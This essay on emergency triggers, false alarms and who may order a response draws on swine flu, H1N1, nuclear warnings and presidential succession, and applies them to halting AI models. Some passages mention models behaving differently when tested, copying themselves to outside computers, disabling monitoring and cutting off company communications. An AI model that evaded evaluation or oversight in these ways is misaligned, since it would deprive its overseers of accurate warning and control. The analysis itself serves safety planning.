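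Some organizations have tied their own actions to the alarm. In 2009 several European governments had vaccine contracts that came into force at phase 6, and those contracts later fed a political dispute over H1N1. IPPS is the secretariat of an international effort to have tests, treatments and vaccines ready within 100 days of an emergency. Its *Day Zero* (2026) counted the 100 days from the Ebola declaration. They ended on 25 August, and in late November WHO was still calling for faster trials of candidate vaccines. Tying an action to a declaration therefore at least gives outsiders a date to check, even if the people responsible miss it.

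### Working back from the harm

Suppose a harm doubles every 3 days and the response takes 12 days to have any effect. The harm will double four times while everyone waits, and end up 16 times as large (2⁴). If leaders want to keep infections below 16,000, they have to give the order at 1,000. In general:

trigger level = level to avoid × 2^(−lead time ÷ doubling time)

This is the most generous version, because it assumes leaders know the current number and decide at once. If their figures are six days old, the harm has since doubled twice, and the trigger has to be 250 reported infections. If a committee then takes a week to agree, as in January 2020, the harm grows about fivefold (2^(7/3)), so the committee has to start work at about 50 reported infections.

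The result also depends heavily on the doubling time, which is hard to estimate early on. If infections double every 2 days, they grow 64-fold in 12 days, and an order given at 1,000 infections takes effect at 64,000. Planners should therefore use the fast end of the plausible range. They can also shorten the lead time. Cutting it from 12 days to 6 would raise the trigger from 1,000 infections to 4,000, when the evidence would be much better. At 50 reported infections the evidence is poor, and many outbreaks of that size die out by themselves, so a trigger set that low will often set off an unnecessary response.

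### Capability thresholds

AI developers have mostly chosen triggers based on what a model can do. Their safety frameworks list dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, and call for stronger safeguards once a model has them. These triggers come early because a model can have a capability for months before anyone misuses it.

It is hard to tell when a model has crossed such a threshold. Nobody can ethically run the real test, so developers use substitutes such as written questions about virology. A model that fails these may still succeed with better instructions, more tools or more computing time. Models can also often distinguish a test from ordinary use, and may behave differently when tested.

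Developers have sometimes dealt with this by reversing the burden of proof. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for biological and similar weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent that July, without definitive evidence that the agent had reached OpenAI's own threshold. This is a good rule when the safeguards are easy to apply. It would be much harder to follow if it required stopping a product launch, since a developer can nearly always find some reason to think the test results overstate a model's capabilities.

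The lead-time formula applies here too, but a developer that tests only finished models could learn too late that the trigger has been crossed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a measure of hacking ability doubles every four months, and that a developer needs a year to secure its computers against a model at the dangerous level. The trigger should be at one eighth of that level. If each finished model scores four times as high as the last, one could fall just short of the trigger and the next could reach nearly half the dangerous level. The developer would then have about four months to do a year's work. Testing during training, at intervals shorter than the doubling time, would reveal the crossing sooner.

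### Incident reports

Governments have relied more on incidents. California requires incident reports within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The governor wants to cut the 15-day deadline to 48 hours. From January 2027, New York will require reports within 72 hours. The table shows how much a harm would grow by the reporting deadline.

| Deadline | If the harm doubles every 3 days | If it doubles every day |
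|---|---|---|
| 24 hours, as for outbreaks | 1.3 times | 2 times |
| 48 hours, proposed in California | 1.6 times | 4 times |
| 72 hours, New York | 2 times | 8 times |
| 15 days, California | 32 times | About 33,000 times |

Real incidents would hit some limit well before growing 33,000-fold. Even so, a 15-day deadline is nearly useless for stopping an incident that is spreading, though it is suitable for learning from accidents. The 15 days also begin only when the developer discovers the incident, so a company with poor monitoring gets more time.

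The wording of the law matters as much as the deadline. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) point out that California counts loss of control as a reportable incident, but that the term has no agreed definition. They expect this to cause both false alarms and missed warnings, and the definitions they collect show why. A 2025 Senate bill includes any AI system that operates beyond the scope its designers intended, which could cover an ordinary software fault. A statement by researchers who met in Singapore requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control", and a trigger that required this would come too late to help. California's own definition counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, so a model that copied itself to outside computers but had not yet hurt anyone might not qualify under that heading.

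Stix and colleagues propose three degrees instead. "Deviation" covers events that do some harm but are fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and does the greatest possible harm, such as human extinction. The degrees differ in severity and persistence, so the scale avoids the main fault of the 2009 phases. However, both qualities are easier to judge afterwards, and strict loss of control can't serve as a trigger because it is permanent. A usable alarm would have to go off during a deviation that shows signs of getting worse, such as when a system has begun copying itself or has disabled its monitoring.

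### An international AI alarm

Some policy researchers want governments to agree on how to declare an international AI emergency. The Future Society, a think tank, has called for an emergency playbook that borrows from existing crisis rules, and the health regulations are the obvious model. An AI version of Annex 2 might ask whether an incident is serious, whether the developer can explain it, whether the system could reach computers in other countries, and whether the developer has failed to stop it. Two yes answers would require a call to an international contact point within hours. An official, working with a standing panel of experts, would then decide whether to declare an emergency.

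The order of events in May 2026, with the official declaring first and convening the panel afterwards, would suit AI better than the older practice, because a 48-hour consultation would be too slow for a system that spreads in minutes. Getting incidents reported in the first place is a harder problem. Health ministries have their own clinics and laboratories, whereas a government usually depends on the developer to learn what a model has done. A developer that reports an incident may lose customers, and its government may fear that the report would help a foreign rival.

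Governments could reduce that fear by promising not to ban a company's products merely because it reported a problem. They could also require companies to take a few easy steps when an alarm is raised, such as preserving records, sharing signs that would help others recognize the system, and making a named engineer available by phone. Companies would have little reason to resist these steps even if the alarm might be false, and other countries could start looking for the system on their own networks the same day.

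## Allowing for false alarms

A trigger low enough to leave time for a response will sometimes set off an unnecessary one. How many false alarms leaders should accept depends on the cost of responding and the loss it would prevent. If a response would prevent a loss 20 times its cost, it is worthwhile whenever the chance that the threat is real is above 1 in 20, or 5%.

Leaders who follow this rule will usually look foolish. At exactly 5%, 19 alarms in 20 are false, and the first five are all false 77% of the time (0.95⁵). Leaders are more likely than not to have faced a real threat only after 14 alarms. Five false alarms in a row are weak evidence that the trigger is too sensitive, though critics will say it is. If only 1% of alarms were real, the same run would happen 95% of the time, which isn't much more than 77%.

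The people who sound the alarm have to keep their jobs and the public's attention through a long run of apparent mistakes. The director of the CDC lost his job partly because of a single false alarm in 1976.

### The 1976 swine flu campaign

In January 1976 many Army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey, caught influenza. One refused to go to the hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. Most of the sick had the strain then common around the world. But on 12 February the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) found swine flu, which normally infects pigs, in samples from four men, including the one who died. Scientists believed that a similar virus had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 500,000 Americans.

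In *The Swine Flu Affair*, political scientist Richard Neustadt and physician Harvey Fineberg (1978) use files and interviews to reconstruct what happened next. They wrote the study for Joseph Califano, who became health secretary in 1977. By March 1976, investigators had found 13 sick men and evidence from blood tests that as many as 500 recruits had caught the virus. They found no spread outside the camp.

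CDC's outside advisers on vaccination met on 10 March. Most of them privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, but nobody gave a number aloud. They agreed that manufacturers should make a vaccine. Russell Alexander, a public health professor, asked at what point they would switch from preparing to vaccinate everyone to storing the vaccine. A *New York Times* reporter who attended recalled that nobody answered.

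David Sencer, CDC's director, then wrote a memorandum calling a pandemic a "strong possibility" and asking for $134 million to vaccinate 213 million people in three months. Manufacturers would soon lose their supply of the fertilized eggs used to grow the vaccine, so Sencer gave the government two weeks to decide. The health secretary, David Mathews, made the warning more alarming, telling the budget director that the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976".

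President Ford's aides told him he couldn't win politically whether or not the pandemic came. One aide also thought Ford couldn't refuse, because someone would leak the memorandum. On 24 March Ford asked a room of experts, including the polio vaccine pioneers Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, whether anyone objected. Nobody did, and that afternoon he announced a plan to vaccinate every American.

The plan soon met problems that nobody had raised with Ford. In trials that spring, one form of the vaccine gave many children sore arms and fevers, and the other didn't protect them after a single dose. In June Sabin changed his mind and called for storing the vaccine while volunteers trained to give it quickly.

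In June 1976, insurers then refused to cover the swine flu vaccine. A baby had caught polio after being vaccinated, and in 1974 a federal court had upheld a $200,000 award against the drug company Wyeth for not adequately warning of the risk. Insurers could not estimate how many people would sue over 200 million doses of the swine flu vaccine, with or without good reason. Manufacturers kept making the vaccine but wouldn't bottle it.

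Congress had little sympathy for either industry until early August, when people who had attended an American Legion convention in Philadelphia began dying of an unknown illness. For four days swine flu seemed a possible cause. The illness was a different disease, now called Legionnaires' disease, but within a week Congress had passed a law under which people would bring their claims against the federal government.

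Vaccination began on 1 October. Ten days later, three people over 70 with heart disease died soon after getting their shots at the same Pittsburgh clinic, and nine states suspended vaccination. CDC then explained that about 10 to 12 in every 100,000 people aged 70 to 74 die on any given day. Officials had expected such coincidences but had not warned the public, partly for fear of discouraging people from getting vaccinated.

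In November a Minnesota doctor reported that a patient had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare and occasionally fatal paralysis, after vaccination, and other cases followed. CDC's figures suggested that the vaccine multiplied the risk of the syndrome by 11, to about 1 in 105,000, and that the risk of death was 1 in 2 million. More than 40 million civilians had received the vaccine by then, which implies about 380 cases and 20 deaths. *Vaccine Hesitancy*, a 2022 review, gives nearly the same rate, one extra case per 100,000 people, although later studies had conflicting findings about the link.

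These risks were tiny compared with those of a repeat of the 1918 pandemic, which killed more than 400 of every 100,000 Americans. Even if the chance of a repeat was only 1 in 8,000, a perfect vaccine would have been expected to save more lives than the syndrome took. But nine months after Ford's announcement, doctors had found only one more case that they couldn't trace directly to pigs. On 16 December Ford agreed to suspend the campaign, and mass vaccination never resumed. Califano replaced Sencer in February 1977.

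### Making the vaccine and giving it

Neustadt and Fineberg mainly criticize Sencer for treating two decisions with different deadlines as one. Manufacturers had to start production in March because of the eggs, but nobody had to start vaccinating until the autumn, so officials had months to watch for a second outbreak. In *Reflections*, the study's closing chapter, Neustadt and Fineberg suggest that Sencer could have made vaccination depend on a trigger that everyone understood, such as a second outbreak of a given size. Congress's auditors similarly recommended that the health department set points at which to formally re-evaluate any program that was based on very limited data.

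Sencer replied that officials had reviewed the program three times, in June, July and December. The July review shows why the auditors weren't satisfied. Ford asked whether anything had changed since March, and Theodore Cooper, the assistant secretary for health, said that a pandemic was still possible and its probability still unknown. By then most specialists thought a pandemic was becoming less likely every week, but Cooper had no earlier estimate to revise. If he had said 10% in March, Ford could have asked in July whether it was still 10%.

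Sencer also had a serious argument against waiting. People need about two weeks to become immune after a shot. CDC's staff expected a new strain to spread across the country in less than two months, helped by air travel, and thought most vaccination campaigns would take two or three months. The campaign's record partly supports their estimates. In the second week of November it reached 6.4 million people, and at that pace vaccinating every adult would have taken about five months. But in August only 53% of Americans intended to get the shot, and far more would have come forward if people had been dying. Some state officials who doubted the threat told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have planned and finished a campaign within two months of another outbreak.

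Thirty years later, Sencer defended the campaign with its manager, J. Donald Millar, in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006). They argue that when lives are at stake, it is better to overreact than to underreact. They report that the campaign vaccinated 45 million people in ten weeks and that its direct cost, $137 million, was small compared with what a pandemic might cost. They also concede that the decision to start vaccinating deserves serious debate, and that a program is harder to stop once a president has personally committed to it.

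Their principle is a good reason for buying the vaccine at odds of 2% to 20%. It is a weaker reason for vaccinating healthy people before a second outbreak, because officials could have stored the vaccine until then, and 40 million vaccinations can't be undone.

### Vaccine contracts in 2009

When WHO declared phase 6 for H1N1 influenza in June 2009, it triggered vaccine contracts that some governments had tied to that phase. *The Public Health Response to 2009 H1N1* describes how manufacturers then raced to produce a vaccine, and how agreements with governments required some of them to switch their production to it. Because phase 6 did not take severity into account, the governments with contracts tied to it had committed to buying vaccine before they knew whether the pandemic was severe.

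France ordered 94 million doses of swine flu vaccine, according to Pharmaceutical Commerce's *Swine Flu (H1N1) Pandemic Spreads Huge Vaccine Orders* (2009). Officials planned to give two doses to each of 47 million people, about three-quarters of the population. Trials that autumn showed that most adults needed only one dose. Most patients had a mild illness. Fewer than one person in ten took the vaccine, and in January 2010 the government canceled 50 million doses. Politicians and comedians ridiculed the health minister, Roselyne Bachelot, for overreacting. Many French people thought better of her in 2020, when they couldn't find masks and remembered that she had stockpiled them.

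Bachelot had to order before anyone knew how severe the pandemic would be. A study of 899 hospital patients in Mexico that spring found that 58 became critically ill and 41% of those died. In August, scientific advisers to the US president described a scenario with 30,000 to 90,000 American deaths. The middle of that range was about five times the actual number.

Bachelot could have reduced the cost of a false alarm with a contract that let her cancel. Britain had a break clause in one of its two vaccine contracts and had to negotiate its way out of the other. A government that pays a little more for the right to cancel can order in July and wait until October to decide whether to go ahead, much as Alexander wanted to do in 1976.

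It's also debatable whether H1N1 was a false alarm, since it was mild mainly in comparison with the pandemic that planners had feared. WHO counted about 18,500 laboratory-confirmed deaths, but most people who die of influenza are never tested. In 2012 the epidemiologist Fatimah Dawood and colleagues estimated 284,500 deaths in the first year (range 151,700 to 575,400). An ordinary influenza season may kill as many, but it mostly kills old people, whereas about 80% of those who died of H1N1 were under 65.

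### The charges against WHO

In June 2010 critics accused WHO of exaggerating the pandemic threat under the influence of drug companies. CIDRAP's *BMJ, European group criticize WHO pandemic actions* describes two of these criticisms. Deborah Cohen and Philip Carter reported in the medical journal *BMJ* that some of WHO's advisers had ties to the industry, including a scientist who wrote WHO's 2004 guidance on antiviral drugs while taking fees from Roche, which sold such a drug. A committee of the Council of Europe, a human rights organization, said the response had wasted public money. WHO's director-general, Margaret Chan, replied that commercial interests had never entered her decisions, "not for one second" (Mara 2010, *WHO's Chan Responds To Allegations Of Misconduct On Flu Pandemic*).

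By then WHO had appointed outside experts to review its response, chaired by Fineberg, the co-author of the 1976 study. Their report, WHO's *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011), found no evidence that companies had influenced WHO's decisions or tried to. Fineberg's committee pointed out that WHO had delayed declaring phase 6 until the virus was undeniably spreading in several regions, though anyone hoping to start the contracts would have wanted it declared sooner.

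The committee did agree with much of the criticism of WHO's secrecy. WHO had kept the names of its emergency committee confidential until August 2010, although five members and an adviser had declared possible conflicts of interest. One of its online documents had described pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness", and WHO changed its online documents without notice or explanation. This made a correction look like a plot to make it easier to declare a pandemic.

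These findings are compatible. Cohen and Carter showed that WHO had failed to disclose its advisers' interests, but not that those interests changed a decision. Fineberg's committee had free access to WHO's internal documents, though it couldn't rule out an influence that left no record. Inside Story quotes two Canadian doctors who offered a simpler explanation, WHO's "rigid adherence to pre-existing pandemic plans". Their explanation fits what happened with the contracts. Planners had spent years preparing for a bird flu that killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it, so they saw little need for a trigger that depended on severity.

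WHO could have avoided some of the suspicion by publishing its advisers' names and interests on the day it appointed them. Instead, it disclosed them a year later, under pressure, which looked like an admission of wrongdoing.

### How officers contained nuclear false alarms

Nuclear commanders have had minutes to judge an alarm. On 9 November 1979, computers at the North American air defense headquarters, NORAD, showed a massive Soviet missile attack because simulated attack data had got into the live warning system. Officers held an emergency conference and checked directly with the satellite and radar stations, none of which had detected a missile. They ruled out an attack within about six minutes. By then, fighters had taken off, and the president's emergency command plane had left without him.

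On 3 June 1980, a faulty 46-cent computer chip caused warning displays to show a changing number of missiles. Bomber crews started their engines, then shut them down because the displays at different headquarters did not match and the sensors again showed nothing.

The Soviet response to the false alarm depended more on one man's judgment. On 26 September 1983, a new satellite system reported the launch of five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that the alarm was false, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles. He said afterwards that he had been far from certain. Ground radars later detected nothing, and the satellites had registered sunlight reflected off clouds as launches.

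American officers settled most alarms with a telephone conference. In a 1980 report to the Senate, Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater counted the conferences held in the 18 months to June 1980.

| Step | Number held |
|---|---|
| Routine conference about a signal | 3,703 |
| Conference to evaluate a possible threat | 147 |
| Threat assessment conference, where commanders could put bombers on alert | 4 |
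| Missile attack conference, which would bring in the president | 0 |

About one alarm in a thousand reached the bomber crews. Checking a second, independent set of sensors took minutes and did no harm if the alarm was false. Starting the engines made the bombers harder to destroy on the ground, and the crews could shut the engines off again. Launching a missile would not have made the bombers any safer, and it could not have been reversed.

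Even a reversible step can frighten an opponent who sees it. Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to President Carter to protest the 1979 error. These alarms also came in peacetime, when officers had good reason to doubt that anyone would attack. During a crisis over Berlin or Cuba, they might have found the same displays more convincing.

### Whether people stop listening

About three in four American tornado warnings are false, which has let researchers test whether people start to ignore them. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter studied tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found more deaths and injuries in places with more false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm rate was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths. In 2015 Joseph Trainor and colleagues reported that, in a survey of about 800 people, those in counties with more false alarms were less likely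 to have taken protective action.

JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues disagreed in 2019. They surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and found no link between a county's false-alarm rate and whether people would take shelter. People who thought false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to take shelter.

The disagreement may partly reflect what each team measured. Simmons and Sutter counted casualties, which can't show what the victims thought of the warning, while the surveys relied on people's own accounts of what they did or would do. In both surveys, people's beliefs about how often warnings were false had little to do with the true rate. So if false alarms do lead to more deaths, the reason might be that local broadcasters and officials became less insistent, rather than that residents kept count of them and lost trust.

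The evidence is more worrying for staff who answer alarms all day. Christopher Bonafide and colleagues filmed nurses at a children's hospital and found that they responded to alarms more slowly when many of their recent ones had required no action. Engineers paged at night by an AI developer are in a similar position, so the developer should track how quickly they respond as well as how often the detectors are wrong.

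A single large false alarm may also do more damage than many small ones. People who shelter from a tornado that misses them lose only half an hour. In France, the share of adults who said they were unfavorable to vaccination in general rose from about 10% in 2005 to 38% in 2010, after the H1N1 campaign. Other events could have contributed, but the size of the change suggests the campaign did lasting harm.

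Planners can include this harm in the calculation. Suppose each false alarm does 0.5 worth of harm by weakening later responses, on the scale where acting costs 1 and avoids a loss of 20. The threshold then rises from 5% to about 7% (1.5 ÷ 20.5). This increase is small, so concern about false alarms rarely justifies ignoring an alarm that was well above the original threshold.

Telling people the odds may reduce the harm from false alarms. In an experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, participants used advice from a forecasting system to decide whether to treat roads against ice. They made better decisions and followed the advice more often when they also saw the probability of freezing. In 1976, Ford told the public only that there was a very real possibility of an epidemic. If he had said that the odds were perhaps one in ten and that he was buying insurance, people might have been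 less surprised when no epidemic came.

### Pausing an AI training run in stages

The same arithmetic applies to a developer that gets a warning about a model in training. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a 20-day pause would cost $100 million and would avoid a loss of $2 billion if the threat is real. The break-even probability is again 5%. An alarm with a 2% chance of being real does not justify the pause, because the expected saving is only $40 million.

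Now suppose the developer can stop the run for one day, at a cost of $5 million, while staff investigate. The staff correctly identify 90% of real threats and 90% of false alarms. The developer orders the 20-day pause only if the staff are still worried. The table compares the expected costs over 100 alarms, two of them real.

| Response | Cost of stopping | Loss from missed threats | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
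| Ignore every alarm | $0 | $4 billion | $4 billion |
| Pause for 20 days every time | $10 billion | $0 | $10 billion |
| Stop for a day, then pause if still worried | $1.66 billion | $0.4 billion | $2.06 billion |

The one-day stop lowers the threshold for acting from 5% to about 0.9%. It also reduces the number of long pauses from 100 to about 12, of which about 10 are unnecessary, so the developer has far fewer unnecessary long pauses to explain. If the first evidence already puts the chance of a real threat above about 30%, the developer should order the long pause immediately, because the risk of wrongly clearing a real threat then outweighs the savings.

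These results depend on how good the investigation is. If staff recognize only half of the real threats, perhaps because the model behaves well when it detects a test, the one-day stop is the best response only between about 1.6% and 8%. Above that, the developer should go straight to the long pause. The first step also has to contain the threat during the investigation. If the model keeps running, or has already copied itself elsewhere, the investigation may use up the day staff needed to contain it.

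A developer may also count only its own losses. If the company would bear $500 million of the $2 billion loss and other people would bear the rest, its threshold for a 20-day pause is 20%, four times as high as it should be. That is a reason to give regulators a say in the trigger, or to make the company liable for more of the harm.

The developer can prepare for false alarms by budgeting for them. At ten alarms a year like those in the table, stopping would cost an average of about $166 million a year. The board can approve that sum beforehand and record how many pauses it expects to be unnecessary. Unlike Sencer, who had no such agreement with anyone, a manager who then orders a pause on a false alarm will have spent the money as intended.

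## Settling who can give the order

A board that budgets for unnecessary pauses also has to decide who can order one, and who takes over if that person can't be reached. The US government has worked on this problem since the 1950s as part of its planning for nuclear war.

### Successors, bunkers and unsigned orders

Under the Presidential Succession Act of 1947, the Speaker of the House is next in line after the vice president, followed by the president pro tempore of the Senate, the secretary of state and the rest of the Cabinet. The Twenty-Fifth Amendment, ratified in 1967, deals with presidents who are alive but can't do the job. Section 3 lets a president hand over power temporarily by letter. Under Section 4, the vice president and a majority of the Cabinet can declare the president unable to serve, which makes the vice president acting president.

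The journalist Garrett Graff's *Raven Rock* (2017) is a history of where the survivors would have gone. Raven Rock, inside a mountain in Pennsylvania, was a backup Pentagon, and Mount Weather, in Virginia, was for civilian officials. Congress's bunker, under the Greenbrier, a luxury hotel in West Virginia about 250 miles from Washington, stayed secret until the *Washington Post* revealed it in 1992. The Greenbrier made sense when bombers needed hours to arrive, but once missiles replaced them as the main threat, members of Congress would have had to leave before the attack. Planners also assumed that officials would go when told, but according to Graff, Chief Justice Earl Warren refused his evacuation pass because there wasn't one for his wife.

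Officials also drafted emergency orders for a president to sign, called presidential emergency action documents, none of which has become public. The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, collected official references to them and found that early versions covered censorship, the detention of people the government thought dangerous and the suspension of habeas corpus (the right to challenge a detention in court). Drafting an order beforehand saves hours in a crisis, but keeping it secret prevents anyone outside the executive branch from objecting in time.

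### Advance permission to use nuclear weapons

Successors and bunkers would not help if nobody could reach a president in the minutes after an attack. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) reports that Eisenhower prepared for this in late 1959 by approving instructions that let senior commanders use nuclear weapons without asking him.

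Burr (2001) published the text of the instructions, which applied to the heads of the Strategic Air Command and of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic, among others. A commander could act on them only after a major attack on the United States or on large American forces abroad, when there was no time or no way to reach higher authority. The permission lasted only until the commander could contact the president or a lawful successor. But the instructions did not clearly distinguish nuclear from conventional attacks on forces overseas, so if Soviet-bloc tanks had suddenly overrun American troops in West Germany, the commander in Europe could have used nuclear weapons first.

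Eisenhower revised the wording repeatedly so that no one would take this authority "through accident or misinformation". He thought that extending it to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out". He wanted only six or seven commanders to read the instructions, and he asked the deputy defense secretary to meet with them so that they all understood the text the same way. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles feared that allies would find out and restrict American weapons on their soil. Secrecy avoided that dispute but weakened the instructions as a deterrent, since an enemy who didn't know about them might think that killing the president would prevent retaliation. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*, the documents suggest that Kennedy and Johnson kept the arrangement, and unnamed sources said in 1998 that parts of it still existed.

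A new British prime minister handwrites a letter to the commander of each of the country's four missile submarines. The commander opens it only after concluding that an attack has destroyed the government and killed any stand-in the prime minister chose. The historian Peter Hennessy has described the likely choices as retaliating, holding fire, using the commander's own judgment or joining an ally's forces. When the prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unopened.

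A British prime minister can therefore decide by letter, in advance, whether to retaliate, leaving the submarine commander to judge only whether the government still exists. Eisenhower's commanders had to assess the attack and choose the response. Britain can use the more cautious design because a hidden submarine can wait for days, whereas American bombers on the ground might not have survived the first hour.

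### The day Reagan was shot

On 30 March 1981 a gunman shot President Reagan outside a Washington hotel. Vice President George Bush was on a plane from Texas that had no secure voice line. Shortly after four o'clock, Secretary of State Alexander Haig told reporters at the White House, "As of now, I am in control here". Newser's *What Really Happened When Reagan Got Shot* reports that Haig described the constitutional order as president, vice president and secretary of state. He left out the Speaker and the president pro tempore. The line of succession also gave nobody Reagan's powers while he and Bush were both alive.

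Military orders normally go from the president to the defense secretary, at the time Caspar Weinberger. Haig told reporters that no military alert was necessary, then learned that Weinberger had raised the readiness of some bomber crews. Richard Allen, the national security adviser, taped the discussion in the Situation Room. In the transcript from the Hoover Institution, Weinberger says that forces should go on alert or prepare to, as the Strategic Air Command did when Kennedy was assassinated.

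The papers for transferring power under Section 4 were in the same room. Safire (1983) recounts in *Ignoring Section 4* that at 4:30 p.m., while surgeons operated on Reagan, the White House counsel showed them to Haig and Bush's chief of staff. Richard Darman, a White House aide, then locked the papers in his safe and nobody used them, so no one was acting president while Reagan was unconscious.

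When Reagan was shot, the State Department had a contingency book that covered a president's sudden death but not a long incapacity, a former official recalls in ADST's oral history *Al Haig and the Reagan Assassination Attempt* (2014). The official asked for a new version the next morning.

Bush reached the White House about four hours after the shooting. Haig later told CBS News that only Washington insiders cared about his remark and that the rest of the world was reassured. He may have been partly right, since foreign governments needed to hear that someone was in charge. The confusion did little harm because the gunman had acted alone and no attack followed.

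### The shootdown order on 11 September 2001

Twenty years later, leaders struggled to reach each other during the September 11 attacks. President George W. Bush was in Florida and Vice President Dick Cheney was in a shelter under the White House. The 9/11 Commission reports that the line between them kept cutting off and that Bush couldn't reach Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld for some time. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which controls civilian air traffic, missed the first 48 minutes of the military's emergency conference call. When it joined, its representative had no responsibility for hijackings and no access to decision-makers.

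| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9:59 | The White House asks for continuity-of-government measures and fighters over Washington |
| 10:03 | Hijacked United Airlines Flight 93 crashes in Pennsylvania |
| 10:10 | Fighter pilots over Washington hear that they may not shoot |
| Between 10:10 and 10:15 | Cheney, who thinks Flight 93 is 80 miles away, authorizes fighters to engage it |
| 10:18 | Cheney calls Bush, who confirms the order |
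| 10:31 | The order reaches the air-defense center directing the fighters |
| 10:42 | Other fighters begin taking off from Andrews Air Force Base with permission to fire |

Cheney said Bush had approved the idea in an earlier call. Both men remembered discussing it, but the commission found no written record of the call. The order bypassed Rumsfeld, who was trying to find out what was happening. Officers at the air-defense center never passed it to the pilots, because they weren't sure what it meant or what the pilots should do with it. At 10:39 Cheney mistakenly told Rumsfeld that the pilots had the order and had already, as he understood it, brought down a couple of aircraft.

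The Andrews fighters had the opposite problem. A Secret Service agent relayed instructions, apparently from Cheney, to the general commanding the local Air National Guard wing. The general told the pilots they were "weapons free", which left the decision to shoot to the lead pilot. The commission found no evidence that air-defense headquarters knew about the fighters that morning, and Bush and Cheney said they hadn't known either.

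Within half an hour, leaders risked both acting too late and shooting down a harmless aircraft. The commission estimates that if its passengers had not fought back, Flight 93 would probably have reached Washington before 10:23, at least eight minutes before the shootdown order reached the air-defense center. At about 10:30, Cheney authorized fighters to shoot down another aircraft, reported to be five miles away, which turned out to be a medical helicopter.

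Some people acted well without waiting for permission. Air traffic controllers in Boston bypassed their own chain of command to warn the military of the first hijacking. The Secret Service got Cheney out of his office within about two minutes of learning that a plane had turned back toward the city. Ben Sliney, on his first day as the FAA's national operations manager, ordered every civilian aircraft to land, and about 4,500 did so safely. Sliney could make that decision alone because a mistake would have meant delays and lost money, whereas a mistaken shootdown would have killed everyone on board.

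### When Congress can't meet

Flight 93 may have been heading for the Capitol. In most states the governor can appoint a replacement senator, but under the Constitution a vacant House seat can be filled only by election. A 2005 law requires states to hold special elections within 49 days once the Speaker announces more than 100 vacancies.

The House needs a majority of its living members to do business. If an attack killed 300 of the 435, 68 of the 135 survivors would be a quorum, and 35 votes could pass a bill. If the 300 were instead hospitalized, the House would still need 218 members, so the other 135 could not pass a bill. A House rule from 2005 allows a smaller quorum after several days of failed roll calls, but its constitutionality is uncertain.

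In 2003 a commission sponsored by the American Enterprise Institute and Brookings proposed a constitutional amendment allowing temporary replacements. Opponents reply that voters have elected every House member since 1789 and that appointed members would have little legitimacy in passing emergency laws. Congress has never sent such an amendment to the states.

The executive branch's continuity rules are harder to assess, because the text of the main directive, from 2016, is secret. In March 2025 President Trump gave the national security adviser 180 days to review all national continuity policies and recommend changes. The deadline passed that September, and outsiders can't easily tell what has changed since. In 2025 Trump also talked about phasing out the Federal Emergency Management Agency, which runs Mount Weather and helps other agencies with their continuity plans.

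### One decider or several

The political scientist Peter Feaver described nuclear command as an "always/never" dilemma, because weapons must always work when a lawful leader orders their use and never otherwise. Allowing more people to give the order reduces the risk that it comes too late but raises the risk that someone gives it wrongly.

Suppose a company has 30 minutes to halt a model, and each executive has an 80% chance of answering the phone in that time (these numbers are invented). If only the chief executive can order the halt, there is a 20% chance that no order comes in time. If any of five executives can order it, and whether one answers doesn't depend on whether the others do, that chance falls to about 0.03% (0.2⁵).

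Letting more people order a halt also leads to more unnecessary halts. If each of the five people orders one every two years, at $5 million a time, the four extra people cost the company $10 million a year. If a real emergency happens once every ten years and a late halt loses $2 billion, the faster response saves about $40 million a year (0.1 × 0.2 × $2 billion), so the company should delegate.

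Delegation is harder to justify for a regional blackout. Suppose ordering one by mistake does $10 billion of damage, and each decider would make that mistake once in 200 years. Four extra deciders would then add $200 million a year in expected losses. With emergencies as frequent as assumed earlier, delegation would be worthwhile only if ordering the blackout late cost more than $10 billion.

Another option is to require any two of the five to agree. Fewer than two people would answer in about 0.7% of emergencies, and one confused or malicious person could not act alone. But these figures assume that people are unavailable for unrelated reasons. On 11 September, poor communications affected many leaders at once, and an AI system that had broken into a company's network might disable the company's phones and messaging.

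### Who can stop a model inside a company

The engineers who manage a company's computers can usually cancel a training job with a single command, but they need permission to do so without first asking an executive. OpenAI's 2026 monitoring rules come close to giving that permission, since on-call teams are expected to pause an activity if they can't dismiss a serious alert in time. A committee of OpenAI's board can also hold back a model's release, but it is too slow to handle an alert with a 30-minute deadline.

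It can also become unclear who is in charge of a company. In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Within five days the company had gone through two interim chief executives and reinstated Altman, while most employees threatened to leave. Engineers with standing authority could have responded to an alarm that weekend without working out whose orders counted.

In 2025 Somani and colleagues recommended that developers set clear escalation procedures and that governments give employees protected channels for warning officials. A year earlier, Wasil and colleagues had illustrated the need for such channels with a hypothetical scenario in which employees fear that a new model threatens national security but don't know whom to tell. They proposed a hotline staffed by AI security experts and a clearer division of responsibility among federal agencies. California law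 has protected some AI whistleblowers since January 2026, but it doesn't determine which federal official would act on a warning.

### What governments can order

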